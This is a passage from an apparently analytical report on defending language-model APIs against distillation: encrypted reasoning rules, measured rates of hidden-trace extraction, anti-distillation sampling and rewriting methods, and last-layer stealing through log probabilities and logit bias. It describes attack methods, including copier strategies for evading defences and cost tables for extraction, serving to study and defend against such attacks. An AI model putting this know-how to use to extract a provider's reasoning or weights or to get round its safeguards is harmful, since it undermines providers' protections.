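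### Preserved thinking

Encryption stops a customer from reading a block of reasoning, but the model has to be able to use it, so a provider also needs rules about when to accept a block. Panfilov and colleagues reported in August 2026 that they had recovered hidden reasoning from the encrypted blocks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without breaking the encryption. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators of a separate campaign in July manipulated how the model handled the protected reasoning, also without breaking the encryption.

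Anthropic's response is an API rule called preserved thinking, described in its help article *Preserved thinking*. Each encrypted piece of reasoning, which Anthropic calls a thinking block, is tied to the context before it: the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the list of tools and all earlier messages. When a program sends the block back, the API checks this context and returns an error if any of it has changed. The program can still add new messages at the end.

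Suppose an agent has worked on a bug for 50 turns and the conversation has become expensive to resend. The developer's program replaces the first 40 turns with a one-page summary, a common technique called compaction. The thinking blocks from turns 41 to 50 now fail the check because they were generated after the original 40 turns, not after the summary.

Anthropic expects compaction in the customer's own program to be the most common reason that integrations need changes. The rule also affects programs that insert reminders into earlier parts of a conversation or change the available tools partway through. It would make it harder for developers to debug a session by changing an early message and rerunning the rest to see the effect.

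Developers can choose to have the API remove the affected blocks instead of returning an error. The request then goes through and the response lists the removed blocks, but the model continues without that reasoning. Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase the number of output tokens and recommends it only as a temporary measure. For the longer term, it offers its own compaction feature and a way to add or remove tools without editing earlier turns. Both are still in beta, and developers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft have to check whether they are available there. Programs that leave earlier turns unchanged also save time and money, because the API can reuse its stored processing of that text.

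A second rule, on some models, is that only the account that created a thinking block, or a linked account, can use it. Accounts within the same parent organisation count as linked. The rule protects private information in a leaked transcript, and stops a copier whose account Anthropic has banned from continuing with the same blocks on a new account. If a contractor hands a half-finished session to a client with an unrelated account, the API drops the reasoning without returning an error, and the next response may be slower and use more tokens.

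| Model | Context check: accounts created before August 31, 2026 | Context check: newer accounts | Account rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | No | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | No | Yes | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | No | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic began with new accounts because it saw the most abuse there, so the context check does not apply to older accounts on four of the six models. It covers accounts on Anthropic's own platform and on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. People who use Claude.ai, Claude Code or Claude Cowork do not need to change anything, because those products manage the blocks automatically.

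A conversation can also lose its reasoning when it moves between models. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, a conversation that moves to Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 keeps the reasoning of other models, at least on Anthropic's API and Google's cloud. When a conversation moves the other way, the API drops the thinking blocks that Fable 5.2 wrote. A developer who uses a strong model to plan a task and a cheaper one to carry it out therefore has to put the plan in the visible text.

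OpenAI introduced a similar rule with GPT-6.2, according to *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞. If a program changes an earlier message, OpenAI's API discards the reasoning that came after it. Replacing old messages with a summary, shortening a tool's results or changing settings partway through can all trigger this. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which adds cost and delay and can make the answer worse. OpenAI advises developers to add to conversations without rewriting them, and its own compaction feature keeps the later reasoning intact.

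A simple chatbot that only adds messages needs almost no changes to follow these rules. A company that has built its own system for managing long agent sessions may have to rewrite much of it. Honest developers must do this work whether or not anyone is trying to copy the model through them, but the rules protect the exact trace without making any answer less accurate.

### How often attackers still recover a trace

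OpenAI tested its updated protections with automated attackers that adapted to the system's responses. The attackers used six models and had only the information available to an outside customer. When they tried to recover reasoning that the target model had written for an earlier prompt, their average success rate was 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with its updated ones. 日本時事新聞 reports that the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9% when they tried to obtain the reasoning for the current request.

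An attacker needs many traces to train a student, so a low success rate helps the provider even when it isn't zero. Li and colleagues improved their student's maths with 4,618 traces. If each successful attempt produced one usable trace, collecting that many would take about 8,600 attempts at a 54.0% success rate, 510,000 at 0.9%, and 2.3 million at 0.2%. Making hundreds of thousands of attempts or more would cost the attacker money and give the provider's monitoring many chances to detect the attack.

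The result is strong evidence of an improvement because the attackers could adapt, but we can't tell from it which measure was responsible. The two figures come from different models, and OpenAI also trained GPT-6.2 to refuse such requests and added classifiers (models that check inputs and outputs for signs of extraction). OpenAI has begun adding some of the improvements to GPT-6 Astra. Repeating the test on that model would help separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the newer model.

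The figures also don't show how often the new protections block legitimate requests, such as a student's request for a step-by-step explanation, and OpenAI did not publish this. Human attackers may also find methods that the six automated attackers missed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, after the providers had responded to the attacks that Panfilov and colleagues reported. Its high rate suggests that fixing the known attacks had left others open.

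Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports a 90 to 99% fall in harvested data. That figure is not directly comparable, because it covers all the company's new methods together and comes from real campaigns instead of test attacks.

### How much exact traces add to what customers can see

Hiding the exact reasoning trace is worthwhile only if a student model learns much less without it. OpenAI examined this in an internal study of cybersecurity skills, with an Astra-class model as the teacher on programming and defensive security tasks. Two students started from the same pretrained model. One trained on what customers normally see: the final responses, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's tool use. The other had the exact reasoning traces. Both then received a small amount of reinforcement learning.

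OpenAI tested the students on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known weaknesses in software such as browsers, and on SEC-bench Pro, another cybersecurity test. It repeated the tests with different limits on how much the student could write while working. The largest limit was about 520,000 tokens, under a weighted count, and one of the smaller ones was about 16,000. 日本時事新聞 gives these scores from OpenAI's charts:

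| Test, stage and token limit | Student trained on visible outputs | Student trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning, 520,000 | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning, 520,000 | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning, 520,000 | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after reinforcement learning, 520,000 | 30.6% | 38.4% |
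| ExploitBench, after reinforcement learning, 16,000 | 18.0% | 13.6% |

At the largest limit, the student with the exact traces scored 9.8 points higher on ExploitBench and 7.8 points higher on SEC-bench Pro after reinforcement learning than the student without them. The student without them still reached 73% of the other student's score on ExploitBench and 80% on SEC-bench Pro.

Those percentages do not show how much the visible outputs taught it. For that, OpenAI would need a third student that had the same reinforcement learning but no distillation, and the reported scores include no such student. If $S_0$ is that student's score, the share of the gain that hiding the exact traces removes on ExploitBench is

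$$R = \frac{36.0 - 26.2}{36.0 - S_0}$$

If $S_0$ is zero, the share is 27%, and any higher starting score makes it larger (47% at a score of 15, for instance). The minimum for SEC-bench Pro is 20%. Hiding the traces therefore removed at least a fifth to a quarter of the gain at the largest limit, and possibly much more. The visible outputs may have supplied most of the students' skill or only a little of it.

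The advantage also depended on letting the student write at length. OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that, after reinforcement learning, the student with exact traces was ahead only at the largest limit tested, and the other student did better with less computation. This is probably because training on long traces teaches a student to reason at length, so it runs out of tokens before it finishes. Hiding the traces might therefore not hurt a copier who wants a cheap, fast model, but it would most hurt one who wants the strongest possible model for finding security holes.

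OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning can reduce the transfer of cyber capabilities. The results support this for the largest limit, with one student model and one training method. OpenAI plans to test others. More reinforcement learning could narrow or widen the gap. The light round narrowed it from 11.8 points to 7.8 on SEC-bench Pro but widened it from 6.4 to 9.8 on ExploitBench.

### What remains exposed

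Javaheri and colleagues found a smaller benefit from hiding traces, because their copier used a small, ordinary model to expand each visible summary and answer into a full-length solution. The student then trained on these solutions. They only had to be good enough to give the student some successes for reinforcement learning to build on, even if they didn't match the teacher's real reasoning.

The researchers first tried this with an open teacher, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, so they could compare the expanded solutions with the real traces. The student was Llama-3.2-3B, from a different family. Right after distillation, the version trained on the expanded solutions did worse than the one trained on the full traces. After reinforcement learning, the difference on two sets of harder maths problems had almost disappeared, and both versions did better than a student trained with reinforcement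 learning alone.

They then trained on the summaries and answers that customers receive from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. For Claude and GPT-5 mini, they also had full traces, and training on the summaries or the traces again led to similar scores after reinforcement learning. Claude's summaries were the most concise of the three, so making summaries moderately shorter may not help much against distillation.

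This result appears to conflict with OpenAI's, but the two studies differ in several ways. OpenAI's student seems to have trained on the visible outputs without anything to fill in the missing reasoning. It also worked on long security tasks, where a summary may leave out far more than it does for a maths problem. The Llama student had only 3 billion parameters, and a larger one might have learned things from full traces that the small one couldn't. Hiding the trace behind a summary looks like a weak defence against an adaptive attacker who is training a small student on maths. OpenAI's results are more relevant to long tasks and strong students, and in them the defence had a real but partial effect.

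Neither comparison separates the effect of the summary from that of the answer. To decide whether to stop showing summaries, a provider would need to train one student on answers and summaries and another on answers alone. Even the second student's training data would probably include some reasoning, because deployed models usually include some explanation in their answers, and a copier can ask for more. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step. Such an account may differ from the hidden trace and still be useful training data.

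When an agent edits a program on a customer's computer, the customer has to receive the code and every tool call, or the tools can't run. The sequence of calls shows how the agent approached the task, including which file it opened first, which test it ran and what it changed when the test failed. A provider can't encrypt these calls as it can the reasoning trace, though OpenAI does scan their contents for leaked reasoning.

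Copiers have sought this material. In February, Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, whose accounts concentrated on agentic coding and tool use, and over 3.4 million to Moonshot, whose interests included coding and data analysis. Moonshot later also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, which suggests that the visible outputs were useful but did not give it everything it wanted.

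A provider can refuse a whole subject when the visible answer itself contains the dangerous skill. Javaheri and colleagues point to Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards block cybersecurity queries and reportedly stopped a rival from copying its skills in that field. They consider this trade-off sensible for cybersecurity, although people who defend computer systems also lose the model's help.

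## Generating answers that are hard to learn from

A correct solution can take many forms, and a student model learns more from some than from others. A provider that still shows customers worked answers or full reasoning traces can try to word them so that they help readers but make poor training data. Plain paraphrasing and random errors change text without regard to what a student would learn from it. Antidistillation sampling, DOGe and trace rewriting choose their changes using a proxy, a small open model that stands in for the copier's unknown student. Lossless anti-distillation sampling needs no proxy, because it changes only how answers to different accounts are related.

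### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, change the step at which the teacher picks its next token. For each candidate token $v$, they estimate how much worse the proxy would become if it trained on that token. Let $\theta_P$ be the proxy's weights and $\ell$ its loss, the total penalty on a held-out set of solved problems. Training on $v$ moves the weights a small step $\eta$ in the direction that makes $v$ more likely, so the harm is

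$$\Delta(v) = \ell\big(\theta_P + \eta\,\nabla \log p(v \mid x;\theta_P)\big) - \ell(\theta_P)$$

Computing this directly would take a training step and a full evaluation for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the text. For small steps, though, the harm is proportional to the overlap between two directions: the one that makes $v$ more likely and the one that raises the loss, $g = \nabla\ell(\theta_P)$. Because the overlap is symmetric, the provider can move the proxy along $g$ once, in advance, and see which tokens become more likely:

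$$\hat\Delta(v) = \frac{\log p(v \mid x;\theta_P+\epsilon g) - \log p(v \mid x;\theta_P-\epsilon g)}{2\epsilon}$$

If the worsened copy of the proxy prefers a token, training on that token should make a student worse. The teacher then samples each token in proportion to

$$\exp\big(\log p_T(v)/\tau + \lambda\hat\Delta(v)\big),$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature, which sets how random the choice is, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at a temperature of 1, and the added terms are −0.5, +0.5 and 0. The probabilities become about 38%, 52% and 10%, so the teacher now usually picks its second choice.

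In the main experiment, the teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, a setting that lowered the teacher's accuracy from 90% to 89% lowered the student's from 65% to 56%. Raising the temperature enough to lower the teacher's accuracy by the same amount did not lower the student's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the student's accuracy fell from 52% to 40% when the teacher's fell 4% from 72%. Pushing the GSM8K student below its score before distillation meant lowering the teacher's accuracy to about 70%.

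Both copies of the proxy must process every token, which roughly doubled the computation. Accuracy also doesn't measure all the harm to readers. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes correct final answers whose reasoning mixed languages or broke into meaningless fragments. When Javaheri and colleagues set the strength high on a problem about the price of a soda, the teacher gave several conflicting answers, settled on 45 cents instead of 90, then began repeating instructions from a prompt.

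A copier can use the same mathematics against the defence. Allouah and colleagues measured how well each defended trace pointed their student towards a lower loss on held-out problems, and gave the useful traces exponentially more weight in training. The copier has an advantage because it can calculate this for its real student, while the provider has only a proxy. This reweighting raised their GSM8K student from 34% to 52% and needs no extra requests to the teacher.

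Javaheri and colleagues tested a copier who adds reinforcement learning after distillation. The table gives average scores over three sets of maths problems. The teacher lost 10% of its accuracy at the low setting and 30% at the mild setting.

| Student and stage | No distillation | Undefended traces | Low strength | Mild strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, before reinforcement learning | 24.3 | 38.0 | 34.9 | 30.7 |
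| Qwen2.5-0.5B, after | 40.3 | 40.6 | 40.8 | 41.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before reinforcement learning | 12.1 | 18.5 | 17.1 | 14.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, after | 24.3 | 27.9 | 22.3 | 21.4 |

The Qwen results are weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that reinforcement learning can break the defence. For that student, even undefended distillation added only 0.3 points to what reinforcement learning achieved alone, so the defence had almost no gain to remove. Undefended distillation helped the Llama student more, by 3.6 points, and that student did worse with the defended traces than with no traces. The defence therefore held up in the more informative of the two tests, though the researchers consider its drawbacks too great for a commercial service. They also suggest that the Llama student may have done worse simply because its teacher was less accurate.

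Weaker settings had no effect on the Llama student in this experiment. This is hard to reconcile with the result from Savani and colleagues, who lowered student accuracy by nine points while losing one point of teacher accuracy. The two teams used different teachers and questions. Savani's student models also trained on the data four times instead of once, which probably gave the altered wording more influence.

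### DOGe

Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *DOGe*, build the defence into the teacher's weights. They freeze the whole model except the final layer, the matrix $W$ that turns hidden states into logits, and retrain that layer on two goals at once:

$$\min_W \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_T \,\|\, p_P)$$

The first term is the usual training penalty, which keeps the teacher accurate. The second rewards the teacher for token probabilities that differ from the proxy's, as measured by the KL divergence, which is zero when the two agree. (The paper prints a plus sign before this term, but its stated aim is a larger divergence, which requires a minus.) Training applies the second term only to the reasoning, not to the final answer.

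It is not fully clear why distance from a small model should make text harmful to learn from. Allouah and colleagues designed a defence, Product-of-Experts, that does the reverse and keeps text closer to the small model. It blends the teacher's probabilities with the proxy's to avoid tokens to which the teacher assigns a much higher probability than the proxy does, on the theory that those tokens teach a student most. Both methods can work, since Product-of-Experts may withhold useful material while the other method may add misleading material. Researchers have not yet settled what makes a trace hard to learn from.

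With Qwen2.5-3B as the proxy and maths problems as training data, the defended DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gained 1.5 points on GSM8K and lost 2.4 on ARC, a set of school science questions. Among the students, Llama-3.2-1B lost 12.9 points on GSM8K and 18.9 on ARC, and Gemma-3-1b-it lost 22.7 and 31.7. The harm therefore extended beyond maths, the subject of the defensive training.

The baseline for those losses is unclear. The paper's description of its method compares the students with ones distilled from the undefended teacher, but the caption of the main results says the comparison is with the student before any distillation. If the first is correct, the losses measure how much worse the copier's student performs because of the defence. If the second is correct, they measure how much training on defended answers damaged a model the copier already had, but don't show what undefended answers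 would have added.

DOGe doesn't make answers more expensive to generate. A provider could also keep two versions of the final layer and load the defended one only for accounts it suspects. But setting the defense's strength, $\lambda$, takes trial and error. At a third of the default $\lambda$, the protection was modest, and at about three times the default, both teacher and student scored close to zero.

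Gemini 1.5 Pro judged between 19% and 31% of the defended reasoning traces unnatural, depending on the benchmark. Li, Tan and colleagues give no rate for undefended traces, and their stated sample of 30 per benchmark could not produce those exact percentages. In their example of a success, the teacher reasons coherently but adds expressions of doubt and redundant checks. Such a trace would mislead someone reading it to judge how confident the model was.

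### Trace rewriting

Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, let the teacher finish its reasoning and then have a second model rewrite it. (They also use rewriting to plant watermarks.) They searched for the most damaging instruction automatically. A language model proposed instructions, the rewriter applied each one to 100 GSM8K solutions, and three proxy students trained on the results. The score of an instruction $p$ was the average accuracy that the proxies lost:

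$$f(p) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{S}\big[\mathrm{Acc}(S_{\text{original}}) - \mathrm{Acc}(S_{p})\big]$$

The model then saw the scores and proposed better instructions, for five rounds. The winner told the rewriter to restate the reasoning "utilizing an esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon". With a 7-billion-parameter teacher and the much larger gpt-oss-120b as the rewriter, students scored as follows:

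| Student | GSM8K: original traces | GSM8K: rewritten | GSM8K: answers only | MATH: original traces | MATH: rewritten | MATH: answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1 | 5.9 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 | 15.4 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 44.2 | 13.7 | 10.4 |

Students trained on the rewritten traces did little better than students trained on bare answers. For Llama-3.2-3B, which scores close to zero on GSM8K without training, the defence removed roughly 85% of the gain from distillation. The paper's headline result, a fall of 61.3 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B, overstates the copier's loss. Javaheri and colleagues measured that model at 49.9% before any distillation. If it started near there in this experiment too, the copier lost only a gain of about 25 points, because it could go back to the original model.

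The teacher's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 88.8% to 91.6% because the rewriter corrected some of its mistakes. A company defending its strongest model has no better model to use as a rewriter, so the more relevant test used gpt-oss-120b as both teacher and rewriter. The teacher's accuracy fell only from 93.5% to 93.3%, while the Llama-3.2-3B student's fell from 54.5% to 19.9%. A smaller rewriter costs less to run but is less effective. When a 7-billion-parameter model rewrote the traces of a teacher of the same size, the student still reached 30.2%. In every case, the customer also has to wait for the rewriter to write out the trace.

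Difficult vocabulary alone does not explain the harm. When the researchers told the teacher to solve the problems in the same obscure style from the start, students did about as well as with ordinary traces. A rewriter already has the finished solution, so it can compress or skip steps that a teacher still solving the problem has to write down. If that is the cause, people who read the rewritten traces lose those steps too.

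Rewriting reduced the quality of the traces only slightly when a language model graded them from 1 to 5. The rewritten traces scored 3.83 overall, compared with 4.01 for the originals, 2.71 for antidistillation sampling and 2.40 for DOGe. But the rewriting instruction deliberately made the text obscure to non-specialists, so a school pupil who wanted help with arithmetic would probably grade it lower. Allouah and colleagues found that trace rewriting can significantly reduce quality.

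### Lossless anti-distillation sampling

When a model picks tokens at random, the randomness comes from a number called a seed. The same model, prompt and seed will normally produce the same answer, so a provider usually draws a fresh seed for every request. Diao, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling*, choose the seed deliberately. They sort prompts by meaning into groups called buckets, and count how many prompts each account has sent in each bucket. The seed for a request is

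$$s = \mathrm{SG}(i, a_i),$$

where $i$ is the bucket, $a_i$ is the account's count in that bucket, and SG is a secret function that never gives two different pairs the same seed.

Suppose ten accounts each ask the train question from the start of this report in slightly different words, and none has asked anything similar before. All ten requests get the same seed, so the answers will tend to be alike. If one account asks the question ten times, it gets ten different seeds, and the answers vary as usual.

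"Lossless" here means that every answer follows the teacher's original probabilities and that the answers within one account are independent of one another. A customer with a single account therefore gets the same service as before. The guarantee does not cover people who compare answers across accounts. Two colleagues who separately ask for a product name may get the same suggestion, and a laboratory that evaluates the model through many accounts will see less variety than the model can produce. Diao and colleagues recommend giving such users separate access without shared seeds.

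The defence targets a copier who spreads requests over many accounts so that none of them stands out. In the simplest version, which ignores prompts, every account receives the same sequence of outputs. A copier who makes 20,000 requests on each of 50 accounts would collect a million outputs, but only 20,000 different ones. With $K$ accounts and $T$ requests on each, the theoretical limit on the gap between a student's error on its training data and on new data shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ instead of $1/\sqrt{KT}$. For 50 accounts, the limit is about seven times larger. When outputs also depend on prompts, the rate becomes $1/\sqrt{NT}$, where $N$ is the number of buckets the copier's prompts fall into, plus an error that grows with the differences between prompts in the same bucket. In theory, the defence should therefore work best against a copier who uses many accounts and asks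 about a narrow subject.

In the language experiment, the teacher was Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, with its reasoning mode off. The researchers asked each question in ten phrasings. To imitate imperfect sorting, they gave phrasings in the same bucket a shared seed with only 70% probability.

| Test and student | Before training | Ordinary seeds | Shared seeds | Share of gain removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
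| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6 | 73.4 | 62.7 | 36% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7 | 73.2 | 60.1 | 26% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5 | 28.2 | 22.5 | 39% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2 | 32.7 | 27.6 | 19% |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7 | 72.0 | 65.2 | 44% |

(The table uses the paper's scores. The gains on GSM8K under shared seeds given in the paper's text, 11.2 and 35.1 points, are smaller and do not match those scores.) The maths results are well outside sampling error, but the HumanEval difference is only 11 problems out of 164 and could be due to chance. A parallel experiment with image models suggests that the effect depends heavily on the strength of the coupling. At 70% coupling and 70% correct sorting, a measure of the student's image error rose only from 8.5 to 9.2, while perfect coupling and sorting raised it to 29.8.

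The maths experiments each used 7,500 buckets, about one for every original question. Sharing seeds therefore mostly removed the benefit of asking the same question ten times, and a copier with ten times as many different questions would probably lose much less. A copier can also send all the phrasings of one question through the same account, where the method guarantees independent answers. Diao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but did not test it, and they point out that working out the secret buckets would be hard. However, a copier would only need to divide subjects roughly between accounts, without knowing the exact bucket boundaries. That would concentrate similar requests in the same account, which should at least make them easier to detect through monitoring.

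### Whether the harm reaches an unknown student

A provider that tunes its answers against a proxy relies on the copier's student reacting the same way. Li, Tan and colleagues give a theorem that DOGe degrades students, but its main assumption is that the proxies represent the students a copier might use, and only experiments can settle whether they do. The table shows what researchers have tried.

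| Method | Proxies | Students | Attempts to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation sampling | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-0.5B | None by its developers; later reweighting and reinforcement learning by others |
| DOGe | Qwen2.5-3B or Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1b-it | None by its developers |
| Trace rewriting | Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-1b | Three in the table above, plus Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Paraphrasing, more weight on key steps, training on answers only |
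| Lossless anti-distillation sampling | None | Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-7B | Random sorting errors, but no deliberate evasion |

The harm carries over from one model family to another. Tuning against a Qwen proxy hurt Llama students in both antidistillation sampling and DOGe, and adding a second proxy to DOGe changed the results by less than a percentage point. No student in these tests had more than 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the harm extends to the models trained by companies accused of distillation, which are many times that size. Ma and colleagues report that rewritten traces hurt stronger students more. In their main test, this held on MATH, where the weakest of the three students lost 35% of its score and the strongest lost 69%, but on GSM8K all three lost between 80% and 85%. The researchers warn that the effect may not carry over fully to the designs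 that real copiers use.

Defenses that harm a wide range of students are probably harder to hide. Garbled text or missing steps will hurt almost any student, but a copier can spot and discard the affected traces. None of the four papers tests a copier who filters out odd-looking defended traces before training. If a judge flagged DOGe's traces at the rates above, the copier would still keep at least two-thirds of the data, though some of what remained could also be harmful.

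A copier can also try to repair the text. In the trace rewriting paper, paraphrasing backfired on the copier, as did giving extra weight to key steps. But the paraphraser was a small model that works one sentence at a time. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026), which proposes a defence based on changes of style, used a stronger paraphraser, DIPPER, which replaces words and reorders sentences over longer passages. The student's GSM8K score still did not recover. The paper argues that a realistic copier would use a general language model instead. There is some reason to expect that to work, since Javaheri's team expanded summaries into usable solutions, and a rewritten trace may contain as much of the solution as a summary does. Until someone tests a capable repair model on rewritten traces, providers should treat trace rewriting as proven only against naive attackers and weak paraphrasers.

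### Whether to tell customers

Providers have a reason to hide which answers they have altered, because a copier who can recognise altered answers can discard them. *Hiding in Plain Sight* makes the alterations hard to spot by changing only a few influential parts of each trace and keeping the rest coherent. The American agencies' advice to subtly alter responses to suspected accounts also depends on the copier not noticing the changes.

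The defence can harm honest customers when a provider wrongly suspects them or applies it to every answer. A developer might debug an agent using reasoning that the provider wrote to mislead a student model, and a researcher might publish a poor score caused by the defence rather than the model. Neither could appeal, because they wouldn't know that the provider had used the defence on them.

Anthropic faced a related dispute over Claude Fable 5. In June 2026, it announced in the model's system card, a document describing the model's abilities, risks and safeguards, that it would limit the model's help with developing frontier AI models and hide these limits from users. Anthropic later apologised and made the limits visible. Some news reports confused them with the safeguard against distillation, which Anthropic had described in the system card as visible from the start. The episode is therefore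 not evidence that Anthropic secretly degraded answers to stop copying, but it suggests that announcing a hidden measure in general terms may not satisfy customers, because they still can't tell whether it affected a particular answer.

Keeping the changes secret also helps the provider less than it seems to. A copier can train a cheap student model on a few thousand answers and test whether they harm it. An ordinary customer can't practically run that test, so silent changes are likely to stay hidden longer from honest users than from a well-funded copier. A provider that suspects an account can openly refuse the request, or withhold the reasoning and say so, which gives a wrongly suspected customer a decision to dispute.

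## Deciding which token probabilities to return

Some APIs return token probabilities along with the text. A provider can leave them out without changing the text, and customers can see that they are missing. The decision also covers logit bias, a setting that customers send to raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens.

### What customers use them for

A company that uses a model to label incoming messages might send a message to staff when the label's probability is below 95%. This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 95% of the labels with a probability of 95% are right. The company needs the probabilities to check this on messages that people have already labelled, and to move the threshold if the model is overconfident.

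Developers also use token probabilities to evaluate longer answers. *Unlocking Gemini's Reasoning* (Berkowitz, 2025) describes averaging the log probabilities across an answer from a system that looks up documents before it responds. If three tokens have log probabilities of −0.1, −0.2 and −3.0, the average is −1.1, and the last value, a probability of about 5%, shows a reviewer which token is doubtful. Berkowitz calls the average a "grounding score", but that name overstates what it measures, because a model can give a high probability to a fluent but made-up claim. The average can still help reviewers pick out answers worth checking. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer who had used log probabilities as a confidence score lost access to them when moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, and asked for an alternative.

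Users who no longer receive token probabilities can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. If the model chooses a label 90% of the time, 100 requests give an estimate with a standard error of 3 percentage points, whereas a single request used to return the exact figure. Users of a reasoning model probably lose less, because the final label's probability depends on the trace before it. Once a trace has reached the answer "Neutral", the model gives that word a probability near 100%, even if the decision was close. Repeated requests produce different traces, so they measure the model's uncertainty better.

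Logit bias changes the calculation before the model picks a token. If $z$ is the list of logits and $b$ the customer's list of adjustments, the probabilities become

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(z + b)$$

Adding 5 to one token multiplies its odds against every unadjusted token by $e^5$, or about 148. In the restaurant example from the start of this report, that would raise "Positive" from 0.8% to about 55%. A large negative adjustment bans a word, and large positive ones on "yes" and "no" limit the model to those two answers. Carlini and colleagues list research that used the setting to constrain a model's output or to imitate fine-tuning (further training on a particular task). Providers can support some of these uses without the setting. A block-list lets customers ban tokens without adjusting any others, and structured output makes a response fit a format the customer specifies.

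### Why the last layer shows through

A toy model has a hidden state of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens. Its last layer uses the first number as the first token's logit, the second number as the second token's logit, and their sum as the third token's logit. A hidden state of (2, 1) produces the logits (2, 1, 3), and (0, 3) produces (0, 3, 3). Because the third logit is always the sum of the first two, every list of logits the model can produce lies on one plane in three-dimensional space. Someone who sees only the logits can find that plane, and its two dimensions give the size of the hidden state.

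A model with a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 has the same weakness. The last layer $W$ has 100,000 rows and 4,096 columns. If $H$ holds the hidden states for $n$ prompts, one per column, the logits for all of them are

$$Q = WH, \qquad \mathrm{rank}(Q) \le 4{,}096$$

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent. With 3,000 prompts the rank would normally be 3,000, and with 5,000 or more it would be 4,096.

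Computers round numbers, so in practice no list is an exact combination of others. Researchers therefore calculate singular values, which measure how far the lists extend in each independent direction. Here, 4,096 singular values would be large and the rest close to zero, so counting the large ones gives the hidden size.

Log probabilities carry the same information as logits. Converting logits to log probabilities subtracts the same constant from every logit, so the differences between tokens don't change. Subtracting each list's average from its entries removes the constant.

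The logits determine $W$ only up to a linear transformation because, for any invertible matrix $G$ with 4,096 rows and columns,

$$WH = (WG)(G^{-1}H)$$

so $W$ and $WG$ fit the logits equally well. An attacker who recovers the layer this way has about 410 million correct numbers in the wrong coordinates, and about 17 million unknown numbers in $G$ separate them from the original. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) explains how to narrow this down. The model's final normalisation step puts the hidden states on a sphere, so the logits lie on a stretched sphere, an ellipsoid, and its shape reduces the uncertainty to a rotation or reflection. The paper also looks one layer deeper. If an earlier layer squeezes its data through a narrow passage, the logits can reveal how narrow it is. That is another dimension of the model, though, and not another set of weights.

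An attacker needs long lists of log probabilities to exploit this leak. If an API returns only 20 per prompt and customers cannot choose which tokens they belong to, each new prompt adds 4,096 unknown hidden numbers and only 20 known values. Almost any matrix $W$ could have produced those values, however many prompts the attacker sends. Logit bias removes this obstacle by letting customers make chosen tokens appear in the returned list.

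### What two teams recovered in 2024

Carlini and colleagues first checked the method on six open models whose hidden sizes they knew. For five of them, the estimate was within one of the true size. For GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers then tested five of its commercial models. OpenAI confirmed all five sizes and asked the researchers not to publish two of them.

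| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

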